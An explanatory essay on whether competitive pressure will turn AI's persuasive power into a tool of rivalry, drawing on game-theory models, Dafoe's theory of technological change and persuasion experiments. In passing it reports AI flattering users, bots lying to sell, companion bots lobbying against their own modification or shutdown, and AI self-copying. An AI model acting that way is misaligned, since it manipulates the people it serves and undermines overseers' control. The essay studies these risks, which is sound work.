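# Will Competition Inevitably Turn AI's Power to Influence People into Its Tool?

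## What does it mean to say that competition will capture AI's influence?

Conversational artificial intelligence (AI) systems can argue a case, recommend a product, comfort a lonely person or flatter a user, and a single system can do this in millions of conversations at once. Companies, political campaigns and governments all have uses for this ability. A recurring argument about AI's risks is that competition among these groups will decide how the systems influence people, regardless of what users, voters or even developers prefer.

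Suppose two online mattress shops each use a chatbot to answer customers' questions. Both bots are honest, and each shop earns $100,000 a month. Then one owner lets the bot falsely tell hesitant customers that the discount ends tonight and that doctors recommend the mattress for back pain. That shop's earnings rise to $130,000, and the honest rival's fall to $60,000. If the rival then lets its bot mislead customers too, the gains cancel out, some people give up on buying mattresses online, and each shop earns $90,000.

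| Monthly earnings (first shop, second shop) | Second shop honest | Second shop misleads |
|---|---|---|
| First shop honest | $100,000, $100,000 | $60,000, $130,000 |
| First shop misleads | $130,000, $60,000 | $90,000, $90,000 |

Each owner earns $30,000 more by misleading, whatever the other does. So both mislead, and both end up earning $10,000 a month less than when they started. The second owner may have hated doing it. The claim that competition will capture AI's influence means that AI's dealings with people in general will follow the same pattern as these two shops.

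The figures are imaginary, and the result depends on them. If refunds, fines and lost repeat business cost a misleading shop more than $30,000 a month, a shop earns more by being honest, whatever its rival does, and the same competition leads both shops to keep their bots honest. Much of the dispute is about which set of figures is closer to real markets, elections and conflicts between states.

### The terms

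Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by giving reasons that the person can inspect and reject, while manipulation does so by bypassing or exploiting their judgement, such as through deception or pressure on a weakness. Felix Simon (2026) makes the same distinction in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. However, *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses "persuasion" to cover both "rational persuasion" and manipulation, and *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) follows it. A headline about "AI persuasion" may therefore refer to either rational persuasion or manipulation.

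The two kinds of influence mix in practice. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound evidence for exercise and also shames the client's body. A shop's bot that quotes only favourable reviews is also hard to classify, because the quotations are genuine but the selection misleads. The distinction also doesn't separate harmless influence from harmful influence, since someone can give excellent reasons for feeding a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to it.

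Philosophers who write about manipulation between people often require that the manipulator act intentionally and covertly. El-Sayed and colleagues require neither for AI. They count an AI's output as manipulative if it is likely to change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, in a way likely to degrade the person's decision-making. A chatbot can meet that definition even if nobody at the company meant it to.

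Automated influence is the use of AI to change many people's beliefs or behaviour with little human labour, by persuasion or manipulation. A campaign volunteer who asks a chatbot for good phrases and then knocks on doors is using AI to persuade people, but still does the labour. A campaign that uses the same chatbot to text 100,000 voters has automated its influence. A volunteer who approves each machine-written text with a single click falls in between, but closer to automated influence.

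Competitive pressure pushes people and organizations to adopt whatever gives an advantage, because rivals who adopt it will otherwise take their customers, votes, territory or resources. It often does good, as when two shops race to give faster and more accurate answers. It becomes a multipolar trap when each party does best by taking a step that leaves all of them worse off. If both shops pay for a bot that works through the night and then split the same sales as before, the owners are in a trap, even though their customers gain a convenience.

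AI's influence is captured when competition, rather than the aims of users, citizens or developers, determines how that influence is used. The all-night bots are a trap, but they aren't an example of capture, because they still do what customers want. A monopolist whose bot lies to customers isn't an example either, because the cause is greed rather than competition. This manipulation may be worse for customers than anything the two shops do, but a competitor might even stop it.

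### Language models, and how to read an effect

A language model is a program that developers train on an enormous amount of text until it predicts well what comes next. In post-training, they train it further by showing it examples of good answers, or by scoring its answers and adjusting the program to make high-scoring kinds more common. Its answers then tend to shift towards whatever the score measures, whether that is accuracy, sales or the customer's approval. A model scored on sales or approval can therefore learn to flatter customers without anyone writing a rule that tells it to.

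Researchers who measure influence mostly report it in points or standard deviations. If a candidate's support rises from 40% to 43%, it has risen by three percentage points, which could also be reported as a 7.5% increase. On attitude scales that run from 0 to 100, a "point" is a distance along the scale. Simon describes an experiment with more than 42,000 people in Britain in which conversations with language models moved attitudes by around 10 points on average, roughly the distance from mild opposition to lukewarm feeling. This does not mean that one person in ten changed sides. Everyone may have moved 10 points, or one in five may have moved 50, and the difference would matter a great deal to an election campaign.

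A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread. If it is 25 points, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is a shift of 5 points. If the answers follow a bell curve, that shift moves a person from the middle of the group to ahead of about 58% of it.

### The argument, step by step

Stated with its premises apart, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI systems can change what large numbers of people believe or do, at little cost per person.
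2. Whoever has that ability can turn it into money, votes or military advantage.
3. Rivals who refuse to use it lose ground to those who use it.
4. No one can enforce a general refusal.
5. Therefore rivalry will settle the uses of AI's influence, which is capture.

Someone can accept the first premise and doubt the second, which is roughly Simon's position. Researchers can pay people to talk with a model, but outside a study the model must first get people's attention, and Simon thinks that is harder than influencing them. The third premise leaves the size of the loss vague. A shop that loses 2% of its sales by staying honest will probably still be there next year, but one that loses 40% may not. Allan Dafoe's theory of military-economic adaptationism is one attempt to explain when the loss becomes impossible to bear. It holds that lasting military and economic competition pushes societies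 towards the technologies that win it.

The argument also leaves out a necessary premise, that the uses of AI that win will differ from the uses people would choose, and that this difference will last. If customers reliably reward the bot that tells them the truth, rivals competing for those customers will build truthful bots, and competition will serve the customers' aims instead of displacing them.

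### Where the argument came from

*Meditations on Moloch* (2014), Scott Alexander's essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, centers on the gap. Alexander finds one pattern in traps such as arms races, sweatshops and rats that overpopulate an island. People compete for some X and get the chance to gain more of it by sacrificing something else they value. Those who take the chance prosper and the others drop out, until everyone's relative position is about the same as before but the thing they sacrificed is gone. Alexander called this pattern Moloch, after the devouring god in a poem by Allen Ginsberg, and people in this debate still use the name.

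The essay also explains why life is mostly better than this. Spare resources let people be kind and still survive. Physical limits make some kinds of cruelty useless. Markets and elections reward those who please customers and voters, and people can coordinate through laws, customs and institutions. A coffee grower has to sell good coffee to stay in business, so competition benefits coffee drinkers until someone discovers a pesticide that raises the yield but sickens drinkers who don't know about it. Alexander expected technology to erode these protections one by one, and doubted that a society that isolated itself could hold out against outside competitors. He ends the essay hoping for a superintelligent "Gardener" that cares about human values and rules over everyone.

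That remedy is remarkably demanding, and it seems necessary only if competition is close to total. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on another blog, challenges the argument on this point, claiming that the outlook already improves if people are 95% selfish rather than 100%, as the argument apparently assumes. Whether 5% decency is enough must depend on how much a decent competitor loses, which is the same uncertainty as in the third premise.

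Daniel Kokotajlo brought AI into the argument in a 2020 essay on "persuasion tools". These included software that tests which messages work on whom, feeds that select what people read, chatbots, and "coaches" that listen in on a conversation and advise one party on how to win over the other. None of these requires an AI with human-level general abilities, so Kokotajlo thought they might become powerful before such an AI exists. The competitors in this version are ideologies. Groups would use the tools to recruit outsiders and keep their own members, and Kokotajlo thought the likely result was fewer, stronger ideologies and a public less able to notice and solve its problems. Kokotajlo expected the change to be gradual, with some improvement in defences.

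In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Beth Barnes (2021) drew heavily on Carl Shulman's ideas to ask how such systems would come about and who would pay for them. Barnes acknowledged reasons to doubt that AI would be very persuasive. Attempts at political persuasion in the United States seem to have small effects, if any, and evolution should have made people hard for strangers to fool in a short conversation. But existing persuasion efforts involve little time with each person. Friends and spouses probably shape opinions much more than advertisements do, and an AI companion or assistant could spend as many hours with someone as a spouse does.

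The philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar, writing about the ethics of online platforms, used the term "automated influence" for a narrower set of methods than the definition above covers. They meant the use of AI to collect and analyse people's data and then target interventions at them, as advertising and recommendation systems do. They were sceptical that this puts individuals under "remote control". Their main objection was structural, that an intervention with a small chance of changing any one person's behaviour can still move a population, and that this power ends up with a few unaccountable companies. They called influencing populations in this way "stochastic manipulation". If they are right, small effects in experiments do not rule out the worry, because a shift of a fraction of a percentage point can decide a close vote.

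### Three routes to capture

Between them, these writers have at least three different processes in mind, which are worth distinguishing because evidence against one may not count against the others.

Influence can itself be what competitors are after. The mattress shops want their bots to sell, a campaign wants votes, and a government may want obedience at home or confusion in an enemy's population. Barnes put spending on digital advertising in 2020 at about $400 billion and guessed, without a reliable source, that states spend tens of billions a year on propaganda. Training a model to influence people looks cheap by comparison. Barnes calculated that $100 million would pay people $20 an hour to hold 30 million ten-minute chats with a model and report their opinions afterwards. But Barnes also noted that rich industries do not always produce the research they would profit from. The AI company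 DeepMind, not a drug company, built AlphaFold, the system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

States also have their own interest in AI's influence. In January 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay on technologies that autocracies could use to oppress their citizens. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he lists personalised propaganda that influences a person over years, alongside autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

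AI can also gain influence as a by-product when competition drives people to adopt it for other reasons. A firm buys an assistant to handle its correspondence, an army buys one to plan supplies, a student uses one as a tutor, and each system ends up advising people all day. Post-training can then distort that advice. Barnes warned that training on naive customer feedback tends to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear and confirm their existing mistakes. It is easy to ask people whether an answer convinced them, but expensive to have an expert check whether it was right. This is a concrete reason to expect the gap on which the argument depends, even if nobody intends to manipulate anyone.

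The by-product route also holds if the second premise is false. Even if influence over people earned its owner nothing, the rest of what AI does might be too valuable to give up. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei describing AI as "such a glittering prize" that civilisation will find it very hard to restrain at all. He meant the technology as a whole, not chatbots' ability to persuade.

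The remaining way competition could capture AI's influence is by directing it at the people who might stop the race. In Barnes's pessimistic scenario, companies that face unwelcome regulation use their companion bots to influence the public, and users come to feel sorry for an AI friend that "is afraid of getting modified or shut down". Barnes thought there was probably a "point of no return" after which those who control persuasive systems could make any attempt to guarantee truthful AI serve their own agenda. Amodei, again according to Axios, warned that AI companies could "brainwash" their enormous user base. Influence of this kind would help make the fourth premise true. Enforcement would fail because the competitors had influenced the enforcers, so the argument would no longer have to assume from the start that refusal is unenforceable.

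The remedies also differ. A ban on political chatbots would reduce what competitors could gain from controlling AI's influence, but it would do little about an office assistant that flatters its user. Better scoring in post-training might fix the assistant without affecting a ministry of propaganda.

### How strong is "inevitable"?

People who call capture inevitable may mean that it will happen whatever anyone does. The clearest statement of such a strong view is about jobs rather than influence. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that AI agents able to replace human workers entirely are inevitable because they will be so useful, and that the only real choice is whether to hasten their arrival or wait for others to do it. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the economy, so this view suits their business, though that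 doesn't make it false. In *Technocalvinism*, a guest essay for the Cosmos Institute, Luke Drago replies that this belief is closer to faith than to law, since people have steered technology before. Applied to influence, the claim would be false if a law, a boycott or a stubborn founder could permanently change the outcome in even one case.

A more careful version of the claim is that competition will capture AI's influence if competition lasts and no one can enforce restraint. This is the version the numbered premises support, since the fourth premise is the condition. Someone who expects strict and effective regulation of chatbots can accept this version without expecting capture. People can still dispute whether the condition holds, which the conditional claim cannot settle.

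"Inevitable" may also be used loosely to mean "likely." The people who started the discussion of AI persuasion generally claimed no more than that. Barnes gave a 15% chance that "highly competent" persuasion would become possible at least a year before AI capable of long-range strategic planning. This meant that about half of the people who talked with the system, after being warned that it might lie, would come to trust it over their other sources for at least the next few days. Barnes gave 30% to companions with roughly the sway of a charismatic, opinionated partner, and the same to assistants that people rely on to filter their information. Barnes called these "very made-up numbers" and judged the whole danger perhaps ten times smaller than that of AI systems pursuing aims their makers never intended. Kokotajlo gave 5% to the possibility that persuasion tools matter more than that problem.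 None of these figures is a probability of capture, and all of them predate ChatGPT, so they are poor guides to the present. They do show that the worry began as a serious possibility and that the claim of certainty came from elsewhere.

The claim is also ambiguous about how much of AI's influence competition will capture. It could mean that some actors will use AI to manipulate people for gain, which is close to certain, since a single shop doing so is enough to make it true. It could also mean that AI's influence as a whole will serve rivalry, which is a far larger claim. Even a long list of scandals supports only the smaller claim. Spammers, for example, have never stopped lying, but with filters in place most people still find their inboxes useful.

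Counting honest conversations will not settle the larger claim either. If Benn and Lazar are right about aggregate effects, a few actors with a modest influence on very many people could matter more than many honest bots that help with recipes and tax forms. A better test is to identify who decided how the most widely used systems would treat their users, and then ask whether that person could have decided otherwise and stayed in business, in office or in power.

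## Why would competition force anyone to use a technology?

Scholars were arguing about whether people can refuse a technology long before chatbots existed. From the 1960s to the 1980s, several prominent writers treated technology as a force with a direction of its own. Lewis Mumford wrote of "the Machine", which people merely serve, and Jacques Ellul held that people do choose, but under heavy pressure to choose whatever is most functional. A later generation of sociologists and historians, the social constructivists, replied that anyone who studies an invention closely finds people with different interests and ideas, not a Machine. Early bicycle makers, for example, had competing visions, and nothing guaranteed the bicycle's present shape. When Allan Dafoe began a doctorate at Cornell, in a department known for social constructivism, "technological determinism" was mainly a term that critics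 used for other people's views.

Dafoe thought the constructivists had dismissed a real puzzle. Some trends continue for centuries, through societies with very different goals. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he gave the example of farming, which spread although it probably worsened the health and welfare of the median person for a very long time. Its spread would be hard to explain if history were simply the sum of what people try to achieve.

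### Dafoe's theory

Dafoe offered an explanation, called military-economic adaptationism, in a 2015 article on technological determinism. The theory has three conditions.

1. Groups compete for wealth, territory or security, intensely and for a long time.
2. A technology makes new arrangements possible, such as new ways to organise an army, a factory or a state.
3. Some of these arrangements give the groups that adopt them an economic or military advantage.

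When all three hold, the groups with the advantageous arrangements gain resources at the expense of the rest, who can either copy them or keep losing. Eventually the surviving groups resemble one another in whatever the competition rewards, largely regardless of what each originally wanted. In a reply he repeated to 80,000 Hours, Dafoe says that military and economic competition "forces us through" the door that defenders of free choice say a technology only opens.

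The theory doesn't predict who will adopt a technology first or how soon others must follow, and it leaves groups free in matters that bring no competitive advantage. A community can invent whatever art it likes, but if it wants that art everywhere, it will eventually need money and neighbours who leave it alone. Dafoe's doctoral thesis placed the constraints of the natural environment above even those of economic and military competition, since a society can win its wars and still ruin the land it lives on.

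The theory becomes circular if the only evidence that an arrangement was advantageous is that the groups with it survived, because then no case could count against it. Researchers have to measure the advantage separately. Likewise, the spread of persuasive chatbots would not show that they give their owners an edge, since companies also buy things that don't work.

Most groups adapt before they are defeated, by working out in advance what would happen to them. Dafoe calls this "vicarious selection", a term he takes from a historian of aviation. Engineers found good wings by testing designs in wind tunnels, rather than by building one aeroplane after another and watching them crash. Similarly, a general who studies a neighbour's war or a shopkeeper who reads about a competitor's bankruptcy changes course before losing anything.

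This helps explain why a historian who looks closely at a single decision may see no competition. Wars are rare in any one place, and they have most of their influence through people who expect them. But vicarious selection also makes the theory harder to test, as Dafoe acknowledges. If a government buys warships, one historian can say that it feared its neighbours and another that it believed in national greatness, and the same documents may fit both accounts.

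The accuracy of the prediction also matters. Engineers can test a model wing in a wind tunnel because air flows over it much as it does over a real one. A campaign manager has no comparable test when a salesman says the other party has software that changes minds. The manager may buy the software out of fear, and the other party may then buy it for the same reason, even if it never changes a vote. So people can feel competitive pressure to use a technology that gives them no advantage, although we expect that pressure to weaken as they learn what the technology really does.

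### Japan and the gun

Dafoe looked for a society that had resisted the pressures of military competition, and settled on Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from the early 1600s until the 1860s. In his telling, Japan had guns and cannon at first and then "uninvented" them. The shogunate gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until people in Japan had forgotten how. Samurai stayed at the top of a feudal society that wanted little to do with foreigners. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe for 80,000 Hours, suggested that this was possible only because Japan is an island and hard to invade.

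In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived from the United States to open Japan to trade, with steamships that could move against the wind. He demonstrated the ships' cannon and gave the Japanese white flags to raise if they wanted a bombardment to stop. He said he would return in a year with more ships. After fifteen years of upheaval, a new government under a restored emperor sent people to the West to learn its industrial techniques. Several decades later Japan was strong enough to fight the United States and Britain for control of Asia. Dafoe interprets this to mean that the Japanese did choose their own way of life, but could keep it only as long as the West chose not to force another on them.

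The part about the guns is mostly a myth. It matches a story that Noel Perrin, a professor of English, made popular in a 1979 book. Enomoto (2018) reports in *Giving Up the Gun?* that Japanese historians have been rejecting that story since the 1980s because neither the facts nor the archives support it. The shogunate did restrict gunmaking, and production fell steeply after the civil wars ended, but villagers kept guns throughout the period for hunting and driving off animals. In 1687, villagers in the Matsumoto domain owned more than 1,000 guns, while its warriors owned 200. Enomoto also reports that 955 households on Shiiba mountain had 436 guns in 1745, and that the number of guns had grown to 586 by 1836.

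Dafoe needed an example of a society that turned down a military advantage and later suffered for it. With the correction, Tokugawa Japan looks more like a society that had almost no one to fight, at home or abroad, and so had little reason to improve its weapons. It lacked steamships and modern artillery in 1853, but it had never renounced them. Its two peaceful centuries are therefore evidence that the pressure to adopt better weapons fades when Dafoe's first condition fails. They are much weaker evidence about whether a country can resist that pressure.

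Japan's history after 1853 still supports the theory. A rival with a large advantage appeared, and within a generation the Japanese had reorganised their society to match it. Perry's arrival ended the old isolation, but Japanese groups fought for 15 years over what should replace it. Dafoe also says that most historical cases are less clear-cut, because societies copy countries they admire as well as countries they fear, and these are often the same.

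### Who is free to choose, and when?

Dafoe noticed that scholars who study individual decisions tend to become constructivists, while those who study centuries tend towards determinism. He thinks both can be right about their own scale, and compares them to people who study waves. One group has found that wind makes ripples, and another that falling rocks do. Then somebody reports that all over the world the water is highest when the Moon is overhead. The first two groups can fairly ask how the Moon could do that, but they'd be wrong to dismiss the pattern just because they can't see the mechanism at the scale they study. Dafoe proposes competition as the mechanism behind the long trends in technology.

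The same goes for chatbots. A sociologist who sat in on a company's meeting about whether its bot may flatter customers would be right to see a decision that could go either way, even if an economist studying the industry 20 years later found that all the companies that decided against flattery had closed.

However, very few companies make the systems most people use, and a single meeting at one of them can settle how a bot treats hundreds of millions of people. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that at pivotal moments a great deal depends on the ideas and character of the people in the room. He gave this as a reason for leaving the research centre he had founded and going to advise DeepMind's leaders.

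The three conditions can also hold to different degrees. Dafoe says that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, though the fear of falling behind an adversary can still push governments into reforms. Where competition is weak, a society can keep more expensive arrangements. Dafoe takes an example from the historian Thomas Hughes: Britain kept its local power stations, which arguably suited its idea of democracy better than a national system would have, until the extra cost became excessive. Dafoe associates the change with the Second World War.

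People disagree about how many workable paths there are at any given time. *No True Scotland*, an essay on the blog criticalmaas, collects cases in which the technology of premodern societies diverged surprisingly, and concludes that the viable paths are broader and more numerous than we tend to assume. Dafoe is more sceptical. He thinks people often overstate how easily history could have gone differently, as when they say electric cars would have succeeded in the early twentieth century with more investment.

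Still, Dafoe grants that people can steer technology to some extent. Large investments are hard to reverse, as the difficulty of living without a car in a sprawling American city shows, so it is best to ask where they lead before making them. People can also try to bring forward inventions that make a dangerous technology safer. The seatbelt, for example, could have been invented before the car, which would have prevented decades of unnecessary deaths. But this kind of steering requires identifying two workable paths and predicting where each leads, and Dafoe thinks both tasks are very hard. He advises reformers to avoid putting effort into changes that the system will counteract just as strongly.

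### Two rivals, with numbers

Dafoe's theory doesn't specify how large an advantage must be before it forces others to follow, but a small model gives an exact answer in a simple case. Two rivals, who could be shops, parties or states, each start with 10 units of whatever they are competing for. Each can use automated influence or abstain. A rival who uses it gives up *c* units and takes *g* units from the other if the other abstains, but takes nothing if both use it. Each use also lowers each rival's total by *d* units, perhaps because people learn to distrust everything a bot tells them.

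Let *g* be 6, and let *c* and *d* each be 1. A lone user ends up with 10 + 6 − 1 − 1 = 14, and the abstainer with 10 − 6 − 1 = 3. If both use it, their gains cancel out, but each loses *c* once and *d* twice, ending up with 10 − 1 − 1 − 1 = 7. The table shows one rival's result for this value of *g* and for a smaller one.

| What the rivals do | Result if *g* = 6 | Result if *g* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
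| Both abstain | 10 | 10 |
| Only this rival uses influence | 14 | 9.5 |
| Only this rival abstains | 3 | 7.5 |
| Both use influence | 7 | 7 |

If its rival abstains, a party that switches from abstaining to using influence changes its result by *g* − *c* − *d*. If its rival uses influence, the switch changes the party's result from 10 − *g* − *d* to 10 − *c* − 2*d*, which is also a difference of *g* − *c* − *d*. So a party does better by using influence, whatever its rival does, exactly when *g* is greater than *c* + *d*. The result is a multipolar trap, because when both use influence, each gets 10 − *c* − 2*d*, less than the 10 each would get if both abstained. With *g* at 6, each gains 4 by using influence whatever the other does, yet both end up 3 worse off than if both had abstained. The advantage *g* is positional, meaning it comes from being ahead of the rival and disappears when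 the rival uses influence too.

The mattress shops fit this model. In units of $10,000, their figures are *g* = 3.5, *c* = 0 and *d* = 0.5. Lying costs a bot's owner nothing directly, and the damage is the lost customers.

If *g* falls to 1.5 while the cost and damage stay the same, a lone user gets 9.5, which is less than the 10 from leaving the tool alone. Someone whose rival already uses it also does better to abstain, getting 7.5 instead of 7. The pressure to use the tool disappears, even though neither party has become more ethical. If both use it, they still get 7 each, because *g* affects whether they have a reason to use the tool, not how much they lose when both do. The argument for capture therefore needs *g* to be larger than *c* + *d*, which is a question of fact that we can't settle by showing that competition is fierce.

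How large *g* must be depends on what the rivals want. A shop wants money, so it has no reason to use influence if that leaves it with 9.5 instead of 10. A candidate wants more votes than the other candidate, and a lone user with 9.5 is well ahead of an abstainer with 7.5. The damage doesn't deter parties that care only about being ahead, because it hurts both equally. A lone user's lead is 2*g* − *c*, so these parties benefit from using influence whenever *g* is more than half of *c*. With the costs above, *g* has to be over 0.5 for them, compared with 2 for a shop. An effect far too small to benefit a shop could still be worth having in an election or a war.

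The number of rivals also matters. Suppose there are 20 shops, and a shop that uses influence still takes a total of 1.5 units from shops that abstain and does 2 units of damage, but now spreads both evenly over the whole market. It bears only 0.1 units of that damage itself, so a lone user ends up with 10.4 and again gains by using influence. If all 20 use it, each suffers a little damage from every shop and is back at 7. A crowded market can therefore fall into a trap that two large firms would avoid.

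The model leaves out fines and repeated dealings between rivals, which let them reward each other's restraint. Either can make abstaining the better choice. The model also leaves out the people being influenced. If two shops' bots both persuade customers to spend more than they intended, *d* is negative and both shops may end up richer than before. That isn't a trap for the owners, but it may harm their customers.

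### Refusing the influence without refusing AI

In the model, a rival can choose whether to use automated influence. On the by-product route to capture, however, that influence comes with adopting AI for other purposes. AI is a general-purpose technology, which means that people can use it in almost any kind of work, as they do electricity. A firm that did not want to influence its customers might therefore conclude that it had to avoid AI altogether, and then lose to competitors who use it for their accounts and software.

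Suppose AI's other uses are worth 2 units to each rival, *g* is only 1.5, and nobody can have one without the other. Influence alone would not be worth adopting, because 1.5 is less than *c* + *d*, which is 2. But adopting AI is now worthwhile, because 2 + *g* is 3.5. Both rivals adopt it and end up with 10 + 2 − 1 − 1 − 1 = 9, less than the 10 they would each have had if AI had never been invented.

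The reply is that rivals can have an ability without using it. If both could take AI's other benefits and leave the influence alone, each would have 12. At *g* = 1.5 they would do so, because they would lose more than they gained by adding the influence. But at *g* = 6, each would gain 4 by switching it back on, and when both did, they would end up at 9 again. So separation solves the by-product problem, but it doesn't help much against people who want the influence for its own sake.

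Developers probably can't remove a model's ability to persuade without making it worse at explaining things, since both require a sense of what the listener believes and will object to next. But they can train the model to stop inventing deadlines or medical endorsements. They also have commercial reasons to control its behavior. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that safety is a huge priority for developers because an assistant without it is a bad product. Researchers worried about advanced AI developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to train a model further, but Dafoe suggested that the market might have demanded a solution about two years later anyway. This suggests that market pressure can help correct faults that customers notice, but a customer who has been manipulated may give the model a high rating.

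Rules can also limit the pressure of competition. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, point to industries that became safer while their companies competed hard. In aviation, passengers care about crashes, regulators set standards, and an airline that neglects safety can lose its business. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear energy is a closer parallel to AI, because much of the same knowledge serves both power stations and bombs. Some early help with civilian reactors ended up supporting weapons programmes, but governments have also used such help to persuade other states not to build weapons.

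Knowing what to inspect is much harder with AI persuasion than with nuclear technology. Nuclear weapons inspectors can concentrate on a few critical steps, such as uranium enrichment, and reactor engineers can study known failures, such as a loss of coolant. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI's dangers are harder to list in advance because it has so many uses, but they expect this variety to bring more testing and regulation. That seems plausible, but an inspector of a sales bot would have to judge conversations. An honest recommendation and a manipulative one can lead to the same purchase, and sometimes differ by a single sentence.

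### Selection among AI systems

In everything above, people choose which technology to use. Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that selection also acts on the AI systems themselves. He used the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must differ, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread more than others. AI systems meet all three, since companies build many different systems, base new versions on old ones and copy whatever succeeds.

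Hendrycks expects the AI systems that spread furthest to be selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that help them spread at people's expense, whether or not they intend to. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI has more options, so it will sometimes earn more, and other companies will imitate it. A system can also spread by merely appearing useful. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on this argument, describes the result of such competition as "survival of the most addictive". Hendrycks allows that unprecedented economic and global coordination could prevent this struggle.

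The main objection is that Lewontin's conditions also hold for dogs. Breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing, which produced meek and obedient ones. Boudry and Friederich argue that selection reliably produces selfishness only when it is blind, and that AI is being domesticated because people decide which systems to develop and release. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be a grave danger if they began to copy themselves and compete without supervision. Boudry later repeated the point in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), writing that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

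That control may not be secure. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, makes a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which humans choose what reproduces, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. But *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, points out that animal breeders selected for traits that left their control intact, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may weaken human control. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) adds that developers can judge complex systems only by how they behave in tests, which may miss rare and catastrophic failures. It also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions to do so.

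Whoever is right about this, domestication gives little protection against capture. Boudry and Friederich themselves warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe", since people have also bred fighting dogs and an army could select AI systems for lethality. For a company that needs sales, a perfectly domesticated bot is one that sells. The objection is a good answer to the fear of AI that serves itself, but in capture the AI may faithfully serve an owner who is under competitive pressure.

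When users select AI systems, a flattering bot can spread because they like it, even if it does them no good. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that people select AI for usefulness, which makes it submissive and sycophantic instead of domineering, and that the danger is that it confirms people's unrealistic beliefs. In the mathematical model of *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), behaviour that benefits humans reduces an AI system's own reproduction, but people can make up for this by giving more resources to the systems whose behaviour they favour. If they target those resources with less than a minimum accuracy, selection doesn't favour behaviour that benefits humans, even when the AI systems depend on people to restore them after a failure.

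## How far can AI change what people believe and do?

In the model of two rivals, the outcome depended on *g*, the amount that a user of automated influence takes from a rival who abstains. Nobody has measured *g* directly, but it must depend on how much a conversation with an AI changes what people believe and do, and on how many such conversations take place outside paid studies. Researchers have measured the effect of these conversations many times, with striking results. The only large experiment on the second factor, from November 2026, found small effects.

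### AI against skilled persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared language models with the best human persuaders they could hire. Across four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was a person or a model. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic, and a persuader's effect is the extra change in rating compared with that group.

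The researchers recruited skilled people to compete with the AI and rewarded them for doing well. They held a persuasion tournament among 1,154 ordinary survey participants and invited roughly the top tenth to face the AI. They also hired 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, let them choose the issues, and paid them for about eight hours of research. A third group consisted of 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held around 10,000 conversations with the public in their careers. The best performers in each group won prizes of up to £1,000.

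| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |

The brackets show 95% confidence intervals. If researchers repeated an experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true effect. The models moved people by about 13 points on average. In the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect above the models' average. Among participants who started out opposed to a proposal, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a person.

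The AI's advantage was mostly speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies averaging 54 words, while the models produced replies averaging 294 words in under a second. To see whether people could catch up, the researchers brought back 43 of the debaters for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and look up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters then made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but they became only 1.0 point more persuasive, which could easily be chance. They trailed the AI by 4.1 points in the second experiment, compared with 6.0 in the first.

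When the researchers then made the AI write at about the debaters' speed and message length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

This doesn't remove the advantage in practice, since no company or campaign has a reason to slow its own bot. But it suggests the advantage may be smaller on a doorstep or in a phone call, where nobody can deliver 294 words in a second, though Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test speech. They also disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI text, so a human campaigner with a file of prepared answers might do better than these debaters did.

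In the fourth experiment, participants had a conversation of about ten minutes and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a neutral chat, talking with a canvasser increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while talking with the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The difference was 14.7 pence, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1.

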